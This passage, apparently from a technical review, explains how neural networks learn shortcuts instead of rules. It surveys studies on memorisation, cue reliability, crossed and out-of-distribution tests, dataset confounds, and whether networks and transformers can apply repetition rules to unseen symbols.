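The shortcut weakens the answer more than the leak alone does, but the answer is still correct. In a harder task, the shortcut could make the answer wrong. Each input had a cue and two features, and the cue determined which feature gave the answer, so the rule depended on context. In the most demanding version, training left out every combination in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. The cue alone then predicted the answer in two thirds of the training examples. Many kernel models relied on the cue, memorised the remaining third and got every held-out combination wrong. Others got them all right. The difference depended on how strongly a model's representation encoded pairs of components. When training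 left out fewer combinations, the cue alone predicted the answer in only 9/16 of the examples, and most models generalised.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks, including a vision transformer, on versions of these tasks made from photographs or handwritten digits. All the networks scored above chance on the easier versions of the cue task and below chance on the hardest. Scores below chance are strong evidence of a shortcut, because a network that had only failed to learn the rule would perform near chance.

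An addition task tested the leak. Each image category had a hidden value, and the correct answer was the sum of the two images' values. The networks' sums for new pairs were too small, as the theory predicts, and the error shrank as training covered more pairs. Placing two digits closer together made a convolutional network encode them more as a unit and made its sums even smaller.

The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their size, because the networks' representations changed during training, whereas a kernel model assumes they stay fixed. In another test, on models trained to separate the factors in pictures of simple shapes, a larger S did not reduce the error. The formulas may therefore fail where similarity depends on more than the number of shared components.

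Changing representations can also help. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks with very small initial weights solved the equivalence task, which kernel models cannot solve. This is consistent with Gupta and Taylor's networks, which mostly left out an irrelevant context when their initial weights were small. But the networks with small initial weights still failed the hardest version of the cue task, again because of the cue, so being able to form better representations does not guarantee that a network will stop using a reliable shortcut.

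### Memorised exceptions remove the reason to learn the rule

In the two-weight model, crossed examples eventually force the model to learn the rule, because it has no other way to fit them. A large network can also fit these exceptions by recognising each one from its incidental details. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their example is a set of cows and camels, with most cows on grass and most camels on sand. Their simulated inputs had a core feature (the animal), a spurious feature (the background) that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and a set of random numbers that differed between examples. They made the spurious feature five times as strong as the core feature so the model would learn it first.

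Without the random numbers, the model first followed the background and fitted the majority. The remaining errors were all on the minority, and correcting them moved the decision boundary to the core feature, the animal. The final model did well on new examples of both kinds. With the random numbers, training began the same way, but the model then used the numbers to memorise each minority example. The training loss reached zero before the model had learned to use the animal, and it misclassified new minority examples.

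Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with a very large training set. If the example-specific numbers vanish, the model comes to rely only on the core feature. If they are present in enough dimensions and the spurious feature is strong enough, the model's prediction on any new example is almost certain to match the background. In both cases the model classifies every training example correctly.

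The same ability is harmless in other conditions. In a regression task with noisy answers, Bayat and colleagues found that when example-specific features were weak, a model learned the true curve and used those features to memorise only the leftover noise, much as Du and colleagues' network learned addition along with its false sums. When the features were ten times stronger, the model relied on them instead of learning part of the curve.

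Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions that memorisation cannot have improved. It first trains two helper networks, each on a random half of the data and in a way that encourages shortcuts, and records each one's predictions on the half it did not see. The main network then trains on its own scores plus the logarithm of these held-out probabilities, after a correction for the helpers' systematic errors:

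softmax( f(x) + log p_held-out(· | x) )

Suppose the main network has learned nothing yet, so its scores are all zero. For a cow on grass, where the held-out probability of the correct class is, say, 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. For a cow on sand, where that probability is, say, 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The main network can therefore reduce the loss a lot by learning what the background doesn't predict, but only a little by learning the background again.

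Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on four standard datasets and reported accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature on which a model does worst. The first three columns of figures are from runs in which the researchers could use group labels to choose the final model, and the last two are from runs without them:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | MAT, worst group | Average accuracy, ordinary → MAT | Ordinary, no group labels | MAT, no group labels |
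|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 72.6 | 88.1 | 97.3 → 90.4 | 66.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 47.2 | 90.5 | 95.6 → 92.4 | 54.3 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 74.6 | 82.4 → 79.4 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 69.5 | 74.0 | 83.1 → 84.3 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

MAT's gains are large on images and modest on text. On CivilComments without group labels, MAT gained less than one point, and an earlier method that also used held-out mistakes reached 72.2. On Waterbirds with group labels, two other methods scored slightly higher than MAT. Average accuracy usually fell, as expected when a model stops using a cue that is right for most examples.

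Another measurement supports the explanation. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much training on each Waterbirds photograph affects the network's prediction for that photograph, a common measure of memorisation. Under ordinary training, the effect was larger for minority examples, such as water birds on land, than for majority ones. Under MAT, it was lower overall and similar in both groups.

### How reliable the cue is, and when

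The two-weight model predicts that the context's reliability and signal strength both matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the two separately. They laid a texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and set the probability p that the texture matched the object's class. At p = 0.10 the texture carried no information, and at p = 1 it determined the class. Their conflict test is a crossed test where the texture and object belong to different classes, and their texture-choice rate is the shortcut rate.

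One set of experiments used seven fixed image representations and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. At p = 0.10, the seven classifiers averaged a crossed accuracy of 0.569 and a shortcut rate of 0.049. These averages were 0.449 and 0.293 at p = 0.75, and 0.114 and 0.855 at p = 1. Most of the change in both therefore came with the removal of the last quarter of counterexamples. At p = 1, raising the strength of the texture overlay from 0.15 to 0.50 also reduced crossed accuracy, from 0.282 to 0.078.

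Degrading the training pictures did not help while the texture still predicted the class. One vision transformer trained on clear pictures with p = 0.50 scored 0.894 on ordinary test pictures, and its crossed accuracy was 0.725. When it was trained on degraded pictures with p = 1, it scored almost the same on ordinary test pictures (0.891), but its crossed accuracy was 0.037. This comparison is also evidence against the idea that classifiers trained with unreliable textures only seem robust because they have learned less.

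With fixed representations, these results concern reliability and not timing. To test timing, Park and colleagues trained two whole networks with different values of p and then continued the training on data in which the texture was highly predictive. The table gives crossed accuracy, with the shortcut rate in brackets, averaged over both networks:

| Early p | Before the later training | After 1 pass through the later data | After 48 passes |
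|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305 (0.068) | 0.047 (0.827) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 0.50 | 0.154 (0.558) | 0.006 (0.981) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 0.75 | 0.088 (0.747) | 0.002 (0.994) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 1.00 | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (1.000) |

An early phase with an uninformative texture delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. The early phase had a more visible effect on simpler pictures of textured digits after one pass of later training. A small convolutional network scored 0.633 on crossed digits when its early p was 0.25 and 0.032 when it was 1. The "early" in the paper's title is its least secure claim, because in the photographs the outcome depended on the later data.

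The two-weight model helps explain why context so quickly overrides a partly learned rule. Suppose the symbol already supplies 0.3 of the answer when the frame becomes perfectly reliable, with s = 2. Training divides the missing 0.7 in the same proportions as before, so the symbol gains 0.14 and the frame gains 0.56. The crossed output is then 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, which is wrong even though the symbol's weight has grown. If the symbol had already supplied the whole answer, there would have been no error left and the frame would have gained nothing. Park and colleagues' networks were far from that point before the later training began, with a crossed accuracy of only 0.305 on photographs.

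### Whether longer training is enough

These results might describe only a stage of training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network trained on two classes of coloured digits learned the colour quickly, but the digit became dominant later in training. Bayat and colleagues' model did the same when it could not memorise. Mechanisms that handle symbols abstractly can also emerge late in training if the data are varied enough.

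However long a network trains, it learns the rule only if the training data contain exceptions, and it may never learn the rule if it can memorise them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* adds that randomness in the data can keep a shortcut dominant. In the two-weight model with equal signals, the crossed output takes a time of ln 2 / (2(1 − p)) to reach half the correct answer. That is about 3.5 for p = 0.9, 35 for p = 0.99 and 347 for p = 0.999, so the time is about ten times longer when exceptions are ten times rarer. Rarer exceptions are also easier to memorise, because a training set of a given size contains fewer of them.

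It is also hard to tell when to stop training. With the stronger frame (s = 2) and p = 0.99, the model gets all the agreeing examples right at both T = 10 and T = 100, but its accuracy on crossed examples rises from 0% to 100% over that period. Its accuracy on an in-distribution test rises only from 99% to 100%.

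## How tests tell a rule from a memorised context

A test can distinguish a learned rule from a memorised context only on examples where the two would give different answers. Ordinary test data seldom includes such examples, so researchers change the data, and the meaning of a result depends on what they changed.

### What each change can show

| Test | Correct answers rule out | Correct answers leave open | Wrong answers may also come from |
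|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same process | a list of whole training examples | any shortcut that holds throughout the data | overfitting, or too little training |
| Context removed | a need for that context | a list of symbols and their answers | an input of unfamiliar length or appearance |
| Context replaced by unseen material | a need for the familiar context | a list of symbols and their answers | untrained vectors in the new material |
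| Crossed context | context as the deciding cue | a list of symbols, or a weaker influence of context | little else, if they match the context |
| Reversed roles | a fixed tie between symbol and role | a tie to position or to unchanged surroundings | little else, if they fit the old roles |
| New symbols | a list of symbols | a rule that works only in familiar surroundings | untrained vectors for the new symbols |
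| Greater length | a list of training strings, or ties to absolute position | an approximation that fails at still greater lengths | untrained positions, or small errors that add up |

Removing a cue can give different results from putting two cues in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed image networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the networks mostly named the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet50 network kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% after the researchers cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%.

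Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, but the changes they compared were not equally strong. By their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They are still right that a cue can decide the answer in a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network depends more on another cue in ordinary pictures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a network may still encode the shape when the texture decides its answer. A wrong answer on a crossed test therefore does not prove that the network has failed to represent what the rule needs.

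Reversing roles can clearly reveal an association. Li and Webb did this by swapping the A and B lists. An older paper, *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, tested the language model T5 in a similar way. Each answer had its own vocabulary in training, and the test swapped the vocabularies. Accuracy on three classification tasks was between 0.00 and 0.10, where guessing would give about 0.50, so T5 must have learned which vocabulary went with which answer. When 1% of the training examples broke the pairing, accuracy at telling copied sequences from reversed ones rose to between 0.94 and 1.00.

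Testing a rule fairly is harder with symbols the network never saw in training. Their vectors are untrained, and training also lowers the score of any answer that is never correct. If x is new, a network might find the middle symbol of m x n and still be unable to output x.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) largely avoids both problems by drawing random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary and arranging them in ABA or ABB patterns. The model already has vectors for these tokens, but knowing which tokens usually occur together does not help. After two complete examples, the 70-billion-parameter version completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

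Tests of greater length work best when a formula defines the rule, because researchers can then generate and mark as many long examples as they like. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, did this with artificial languages such as aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next symbol and tested them on the strings that follow the longest one in training. Their index B rewards networks that learn a lot from a few examples:

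B = the largest b for which a network trained on 1,000/b strings passes on the next 1,000 × b strings

To pass, a network must be right at every predictable step, except for a permitted share of errors, ε. With ε = 0.005, all four kinds of network scored 10 on aⁿbⁿ, which means they trained on 100 strings and passed on the next 10,000. With ε = 0, which allows no errors, one kind's score fell to 1 and two fell below 1.

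The small tolerance for error had hidden how networks did on the only step that requires the rule, predicting where the string ends. After the first b, a network that always predicts another b is wrong only at that step. On a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, it gets 99.9% of these predictions right without ever comparing the number of b's with the number of a's.

The fourth kind of network kept its score of 10. It was trained to minimise the combined length of a description of the network and the data encoded using the network. The best example made no errors up to n = 35,000, where Lan and colleagues stopped testing. This kind of network was not reliable in general, though, since it scored below 1 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with ε = 0, as did all the others.

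### Counting the wrong answers

In a crossed test, such as the robot test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the rule and the context call for different answers. Let rᵢ be the rule's answer on trial i, cᵢ the context's answer and ŷᵢ the network's answer. Over N trials, the basic measures are

OOD accuracy = (number of trials with ŷᵢ = rᵢ) / N

shortcut rate = (number of trials with ŷᵢ = cᵢ) / N

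gap = in-distribution accuracy − OOD accuracy

In an invented example, a network follows the rule in 180 of 1,000 crossed trials, follows the context in 760, and gives some other answer in 60. Its accuracy on these trials is therefore 18%, and its shortcut rate is 76%. If its in-distribution accuracy is 99%, the gap between the two accuracies is 81 percentage points.

Suppose a second invented network also gets 180 trials right but spreads its 820 errors evenly over nine wrong answers. It has the same accuracy and the same gap, but it gives the context's answer only about 91 times, so its shortcut rate is 9%. Accuracy alone could not distinguish the first network, which has memorised the context, from the second, whose errors don't favour the context's answer.

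*COGITAO* (2025) uses a similar measure for grid puzzles that require a new sequence of transformations. It measures how often a model instead applies a sequence it saw in training, and this rate was high in many of the failures.

If a task has only two possible answers, every wrong answer on a crossed test is the context's answer, so the shortcut rate is 1 minus the accuracy. A score far below chance therefore shows that the network is using the shortcut. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses this kind of test with strings of brackets. Its networks could learn either to check that the brackets nest properly or only to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The OOD strings had equal numbers of each but did not nest properly, so a network that checked nesting would score 100% and one that compared numbers would score 0%. A score near 50% would be harder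 to interpret, because the network might be guessing or using each rule half the time.

Studies of shape and texture often report a ratio instead:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. The ratio ignores all other answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%.

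The set of allowed answers changes the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the standard crossed pictures. When any of their classes could be the answer, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of the answers matched neither. When the researchers considered only a preselected set of classes, the same networks named the shape in 20% of cases and the texture in 30% on the same pictures. The shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 0.16 to 0.40.

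The shape and texture cues should also be equally recognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify them in the standard pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Burgert and colleagues add that the texture in these pictures covers the background, which strengthens the texture cue for a network that combines information from the whole image.

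### When the test data contain the same shortcut

A random split puts the same shortcuts into the training and test data. In the preprint *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examines a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. The genuine articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can tell them apart by recognising Reuters' house style, without judging whether anything is true.

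Verma measured success mostly by F1, which combines precision P (the share of articles labelled fake that are fake) with recall R (the share of fake articles that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A classifier given only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000, because no label occurred in both classes. In a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered the score of a simple word-count model only from 0.994 to 0.981. The model still scored 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights. The remaining cue was a general style of writing, which filtering out words could not remove.

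Splitting the articles by date hardly lowered the ranking of fake above genuine articles, presumably because the publishers kept their styles. Splitting them by subject lowered the F1 of the best word-count model from 0.991 to 0.807. Most of this drop, however, came from a change in class frequencies. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the subject-split one, and precision depends on this share, π:

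P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)φ)

Here φ is the share of genuine articles that the classifier wrongly labels fake. Verma's figures for the subject split imply R = 0.95 and φ = 0.055. These rates give an F1 of 0.81 at π = 0.119 and 0.94 at π = 0.461. Verma reached almost the same value as the second, 0.943, by resampling the test articles.

The rest of the drop is a real loss, since the classifier had wrongly flagged only 0.6% of genuine articles in the random test. Verma instead measures the loss by average precision, a ranking score, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision also tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, so it does not separate the two effects, contrary to Verma's claim.

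DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, did better than the word-count models on the random split and far worse on the subject split, where its F1 was 0.26 and it labelled about 77% of genuine articles fake. With matched class frequencies, its F1 was still only 0.69. Its score on held-out articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so the usual check before deployment would not have revealed the failure on new subjects.

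Verma also took models trained on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements. The models were little better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones, and none matched the 56% accuracy of always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain some of this failure.

Verma retrained DistilBERT with five random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, and the model failed on the subject split every time. Repeating runs matters because networks with the same in-distribution score can behave differently on out-of-distribution data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), training loss and in-distribution accuracy were consistent across seeds, but in some runs out-of-distribution accuracy kept fluctuating as the network moved between competing rules.

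Averages can hide differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks tested on longer additions than those in training split into two groups, successes and failures. If five of ten runs score 100% and five score 0%, the mean is 50%, although no run scored near that. A single run can also mislead. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a hard setting in which only one of three runs of one network learned the rule, even with 65,536 training examples.

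### Whether the model uses the shortcut

A model may not use every shortcut in its training data. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI (odds ratio 2.86, where 1 means no association), but a model trained on the collection may not rely on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated way to test whether a model relies on such a shortcut.

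A language model first proposes surface patterns, each written as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If a classifier uses the pattern, it should give the pattern's label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent. A shortcut rate alone lacks this baseline, and a classifier may favour a label for other reasons.

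Next, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, while a program checks that the pattern has gone and another language model checks the meaning. For a pattern associated with label y, the effect of an edit is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as used if Δp averages below −0.03 and the drop is statistically significant. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, nine met both criteria for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a language model of similar design. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 failed for both models, so a strong correlation in the data did not guarantee an effect on the model.

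As a control, they applied the method to reviews labelled positive or negative. The patterns there were words that express the sentiment itself, and none of the 13 they could test passed. They also retrained BERT to discount the patterns confirmed in MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS, a test set in which words shared by the two sentences often mislead, rose from about 52% to 65%, which supports the conclusion that BERT had relied on such patterns.

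In a check of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not preserve the correct label. Removing a pattern can also change other things in the sentence, and the method often removes several patterns together, so Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them. The patterns must also be simple enough to express as a test on the text, so UNMASK would miss a diffuse style like the one in Verma's articles.

Researchers can also change a hidden state and leave the text alone. Li and Webb averaged the hidden states at the third symbol of the example pattern, once over many ABA prompts to get a vector e_A and once over many ABB prompts to get e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they then altered the hidden state z at that position, in every layer at once:

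z ← z − e_A + e_B

If the network represents the role separately from the symbol and uses it, its answer should change to the one ABB requires. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes this way. It was near zero in some networks whose in-distribution accuracy was close to the maximum. A high flip rate is direct evidence that the network uses the role vectors, but a low one is less conclusive, because the network might encode roles in a way the averages do not capture.

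### A perfect score without recognising the object

Even perfect OOD accuracy may come from a method that works only for one task. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built two tasks on 32 × 32 pixel grids. Each picture has one red or blue object on a black canvas, and a separate input specifies an action. The network must move the object six pixels left or up in Translate, and turn it by 90 or 180 degrees in Rotate. An answer counts as correct only if the whole picture is right.

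Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations for each task. Training used four of them. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training combination in one property (distance 1) and one differs in two (distance 2). Size and position varied freely throughout.

The researchers compared six networks with 4.4 to 6.2 million parameters. On Translate at distance 1, a transformer got about 40% of pictures right, a convolutional network and a plain multilayer network each got at most 10%, and a network designed to recognise separate objects got 1.3%. None of these four produced a correct picture at distance 2. Nearly all of the convolutional network's errors at distance 1 showed the right object moved in the wrong direction, because the network used the object's appearance as a context for the action and applied only the action that had gone with that kind of object in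 training.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed the other two networks, which have a final layer that copies pixels from the input to the output. APLN, whose final layer can move only whole rows and columns, scored 100% on Translate at both distances. APN selects a source for each pixel separately. It levelled off at about 80% on Translate, partly because matching the parameter counts left it with a much smaller layer before the copying step. On Rotate, both solved some of the distance 1 pictures, but none of the six networks generalised meaningfully.

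The copying layer allowed the researchers to trace each output pixel to its source. A network that had identified the object would move the object's pixels and leave the canvas where it was. APLN moved rows and columns with the canvas included, and the picture still came out right because one black pixel looks like another. To measure this, the researchers compared each pixel's displacement d with the displacement d* expected from moving only the object:

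M = mean of ‖d* − d‖² / mean of ‖d_random − d‖²

Here d_random is the displacement under a random shuffle of all pixels. They calculated M separately for the object and for the canvas, where d* is zero. In most cases M was low for the object but about 0.5 for the canvas. In Translate, a hand-written program that finds the object and moves nothing else scored 0 for both the object and the canvas.

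For APLN, part of this result follows from the design, because a layer that can move only whole lines must move some of the canvas with the object, even if earlier layers have recognised the object. APN is better evidence, because its final layer could have moved the object alone but moved the canvas as well. The results on Rotate also support the researchers' explanation, since moving whole lines works well for shifting an object but cannot in general turn it by 90 degrees. APLN's perfect score on Translate therefore came largely from a constraint its designers chose to suit that task.

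## Repetition rules and symbols never seen in training

Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how much designers must build into a network before it can apply a repetition rule, such as ABA, to symbols that never appeared in training.

Much of the argument goes back to a 1999 experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and his co-workers played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable strings. Some infants heard ABA strings such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB strings such as "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard strings of new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers timed how long the infants looked towards a light beside the loudspeaker. Because every test syllable was new, the infants could not tell the patterns apart by remembering which syllables had followed one another.

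*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of Marcus's experiment. In the first version, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer when the strings followed the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average. But some ABA strings also had consonants that went from voiced to unvoiced and back, so infants could have tracked voicing instead of repetition. Marcus's team removed this clue in a second version, and 15 of 16 infants again looked longer. A third version compared AAB with ABB. Both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing one, yet all 16 looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. Marcus concluded that infants can learn rules about variables as well as statistics about particular syllables.

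Larger experiments have not confirmed this. In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) played the original recordings to 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 6.60 seconds when it was not. One laboratory failed to randomise the order of the test strings, another lost some trials, and the synthetic syllables were English. Visser and colleagues then made new syllables to suit many language backgrounds and analysed 650 infants, aged 5 to 12 months, from 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence of no effect, and only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning when analysed on its own.

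Looking time is an indirect measure because an infant who notices the change may prefer either the new pattern or the familiar one. Published experiments have found both preferences, which could cancel out in an average. Even so, the claim that seven-month-olds reliably learn such rules from two minutes of speech now has little support.

### Weights that training never changes

Marcus also argued that the standard networks of the time could not learn such a rule, and this argument does not depend on what infants can do. Suppose a network has one input unit for each symbol at each position. The unit is 1 when its symbol is there and 0 when it is not. A hidden unit h then receives

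z_h = Σ_i W_hi x_i + b_h

where x_i is the value of input unit i, W_hi is the weight from that unit and b_h is a constant that training also adjusts. The gradient of the loss for one weight is

∂L/∂W_hi = (∂L/∂z_h) · x_i

If symbol i never appears in training, x_i is always 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. Weight decay would shrink the weight towards 0, but the network would still learn nothing about the symbol.

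Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, analyse a simpler rule than ABA. A two-letter word is good if its letters are the same. The learner sees good words such as AA and CC and bad ones such as GA, but no word that contains Y or Z. It must then judge YY and YZ. They expect people to accept YY and reject YZ. They know of no one who has run this exact experiment, though they cite related ones with speech sounds.

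Let U_Y be the weights from Y's unit in the first position, and let V_Y and V_Z be the weights from the units of Y and Z in the second position. The hidden layer receives

YY: U_Y + V_Y + b

YZ: U_Y + V_Z + b

Training never adjusts V_Y and V_Z, so they remain random numbers from the same distribution. If a network scores YY above YZ, an equally likely set of starting weights, with V_Y and V_Z exchanged, gives a network that scores YZ above YY. Adding hidden layers doesn't help, because the later layers receive no other information about the two letters.

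### The symmetry argument

Tupper and Shahriari generalise this reasoning to any learning algorithm. Let ℒ(D, w) be the score that the algorithm gives to a word w after training on data D. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps Y and Z in the second position only. It turns YY into YZ and ZZ into ZY, and leaves words that end in any other letter unchanged.

The argument needs two conditions:

- **Data:** relabelling every training word, without changing which words are good, gives back the same training data, so σ(D) = D.
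- **Algorithm:** relabelling both the training data and the test word leaves the score unchanged, so ℒ(σ(D), σ(w)) = ℒ(D, w).

If both hold, then

ℒ(D, YY) = ℒ(σ(D), YZ) = ℒ(D, YZ)

The algorithm gives the same score to a word that follows the rule and to one that breaks it, so it has not learned the rule. If the starting weights are random, the scores are equal on average over many training runs, but a single network may still give YY a higher score by chance.

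The training data can include Y and Z and still meet the condition. Both letters can appear in the first position, because σ does not change them there. They can also appear in the second position if they are interchangeable. For example, if the data label AY, AZ, BY and BZ as bad, applying σ gives back the same data. A learner can therefore see both letters many times and still have no reason to prefer YY. Adding YY to the training data as a good word would break the condition, but then the learner would no longer be extending the rule to that word.

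The algorithm condition holds for an ordinary fully connected network with one input unit per letter and position, as the calculation with V_Y and V_Z illustrates. Tupper and Shahriari confirmed the prediction by training networks on the 24 words AA to XX and 48 random mismatched words from the same letters. They averaged the scores over 40 repetitions. With one hidden layer, AA scored near 1, YY and ZZ scored about 0.3, and the other words with Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. Two or three hidden layers gave similar results. YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY had the same score within statistical error.

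They also tried distributed codes, in which each letter is a random string of 26 ones and zeros. Y then shares input units with other letters, so training does adjust the weights Y uses. The networks still failed. YY and ZZ now scored above 0.5, but so did YZ and ZY.

The theorem does not guarantee this second failure. With distributed codes, YY contains the same string of bits twice and YZ does not, and swapping the codes of Y and Z in one position usually changes how they overlap with the codes of other letters. The algorithm condition therefore need not hold, and a network could in principle learn to compare the two halves of the input bit by bit. These networks were trained on only 72 words made from 24 letters, so their failure is weak evidence about networks with more varied training data.

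### What has to be added

To prefer YY on average, a learner must break at least one of the two conditions. Tupper and Shahriari mention several ways to change the algorithm, including a copying operation, a special code for identical letters, and weights shared between connections. The simple formulas here illustrate what such changes add.

Let x_i and y_i be the input units for letter i in the first and second positions. A designer could add one unit that measures the total difference between the letters:

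d = Σ_i |x_i − y_i|

This is 0 for every identical pair and 2 for every other pair, so a network that learns what the two values mean from AA and AB can apply that knowledge to YY and YZ. The designer has supplied the comparison, so the network only has to learn which result is good.

Weight sharing supplies less. Suppose the network applies one small filter to the pair (x_i, y_i) for every letter and adds up the results:

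h = Σ_i max(0, p x_i + q y_i + r)

Training can find p = 1, q = 1 and r = −1. The sum is then 1 if the letters are the same and 0 if they differ. Training on any letter adjusts the same three numbers, so they also work for Y. The designer has built the network to treat all letters alike and to process the two units for each letter together, but has not built in a test for identical letters.

| Added to the network | Value for YY | Value for YZ | Result |
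|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for the total difference | 0, as for AA | 2, as for AB | both correct |
| A separate difference unit for each letter | all 0, as for AA | 1 at two units with untrained weights | only YY reliable |
| One filter shared by all letters | 1, as for AA | 0, as for AB | both correct |

The middle row shows that a comparison alone may not be enough. If each letter has its own difference unit, |x_i − y_i|, the units for Y and Z are always 0 in training, so their weights never change. With small starting weights, the network may then treat YZ as a matching pair. An ordinary convolutional network reading a sequence shares weights only between positions. This can transfer what the network learned about Y in one position to the other, but it can't help with a letter that appeared in neither. Some newer designs keep roles and symbols in separate memories.

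Earlier training can also supply what is missing. Elman's network could use "boy" in a new position because of what it had learned from the word's other contexts. This answers Marcus only in part, because a completely new word has no earlier contexts for the network to learn from.

### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* gives a general definition of these tasks and shows that transformers can solve many of them. In this paper, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, call a string with placeholders a template. The same-or-different task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. ABA and ABB become αβα and αββ. A template can also contain ordinary symbols, as in this short program:

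α = 1; β = −1; print(α)

Its label is +1, and the label of the version that ends in print(β) is −1.

Different placeholders must be replaced by different symbols, and none of those symbols may already occur in the template. For example, ααβST matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, where α and β are both Q, or QQSST, where β is the S that the template already contains. A model generalises to unseen symbols if its output is close to the template's label for every matching string, including strings made of symbols that did not appear in training.

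Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that ordinary fully connected networks fail to apply repetition rules to unseen symbols, however much training data they have. The reason is easiest to see in a kernel model, whose answers depend on similarities to the training examples. Suppose similarity depends only on how many positions agree, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's analysis. If the model is trained on AA, BB, AB and BA and tested on CC and CD, neither test string agrees with any training string at any position. Both therefore have the same similarity to every training string, and the model must give them the same answer.

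A transformer can compare the symbols within a string. If each symbol is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the vectors of a string are the rows of a matrix X, then XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol. It has a 1 for positions 1 and 3 in ABA, and for positions 2 and 3 in ABB, whatever symbols A and B are. Attention multiplies the vectors at different positions to compute how much information to copy between them, so it has access to XXᵀ.

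This also explains why Tupper and Shahriari's theorem does not rule out a transformer learning the rule. A transformer uses the same embedding for Y in both positions, so swapping Y and Z in only the second position is no longer a harmless relabelling. Swapping them in both positions is still harmless, but that turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY, and the rule gives both words in each pair the same answer.

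The theorem for transformers has a bound on the error. With n training examples, the output f̂(x) for a string x that matches template z satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ)

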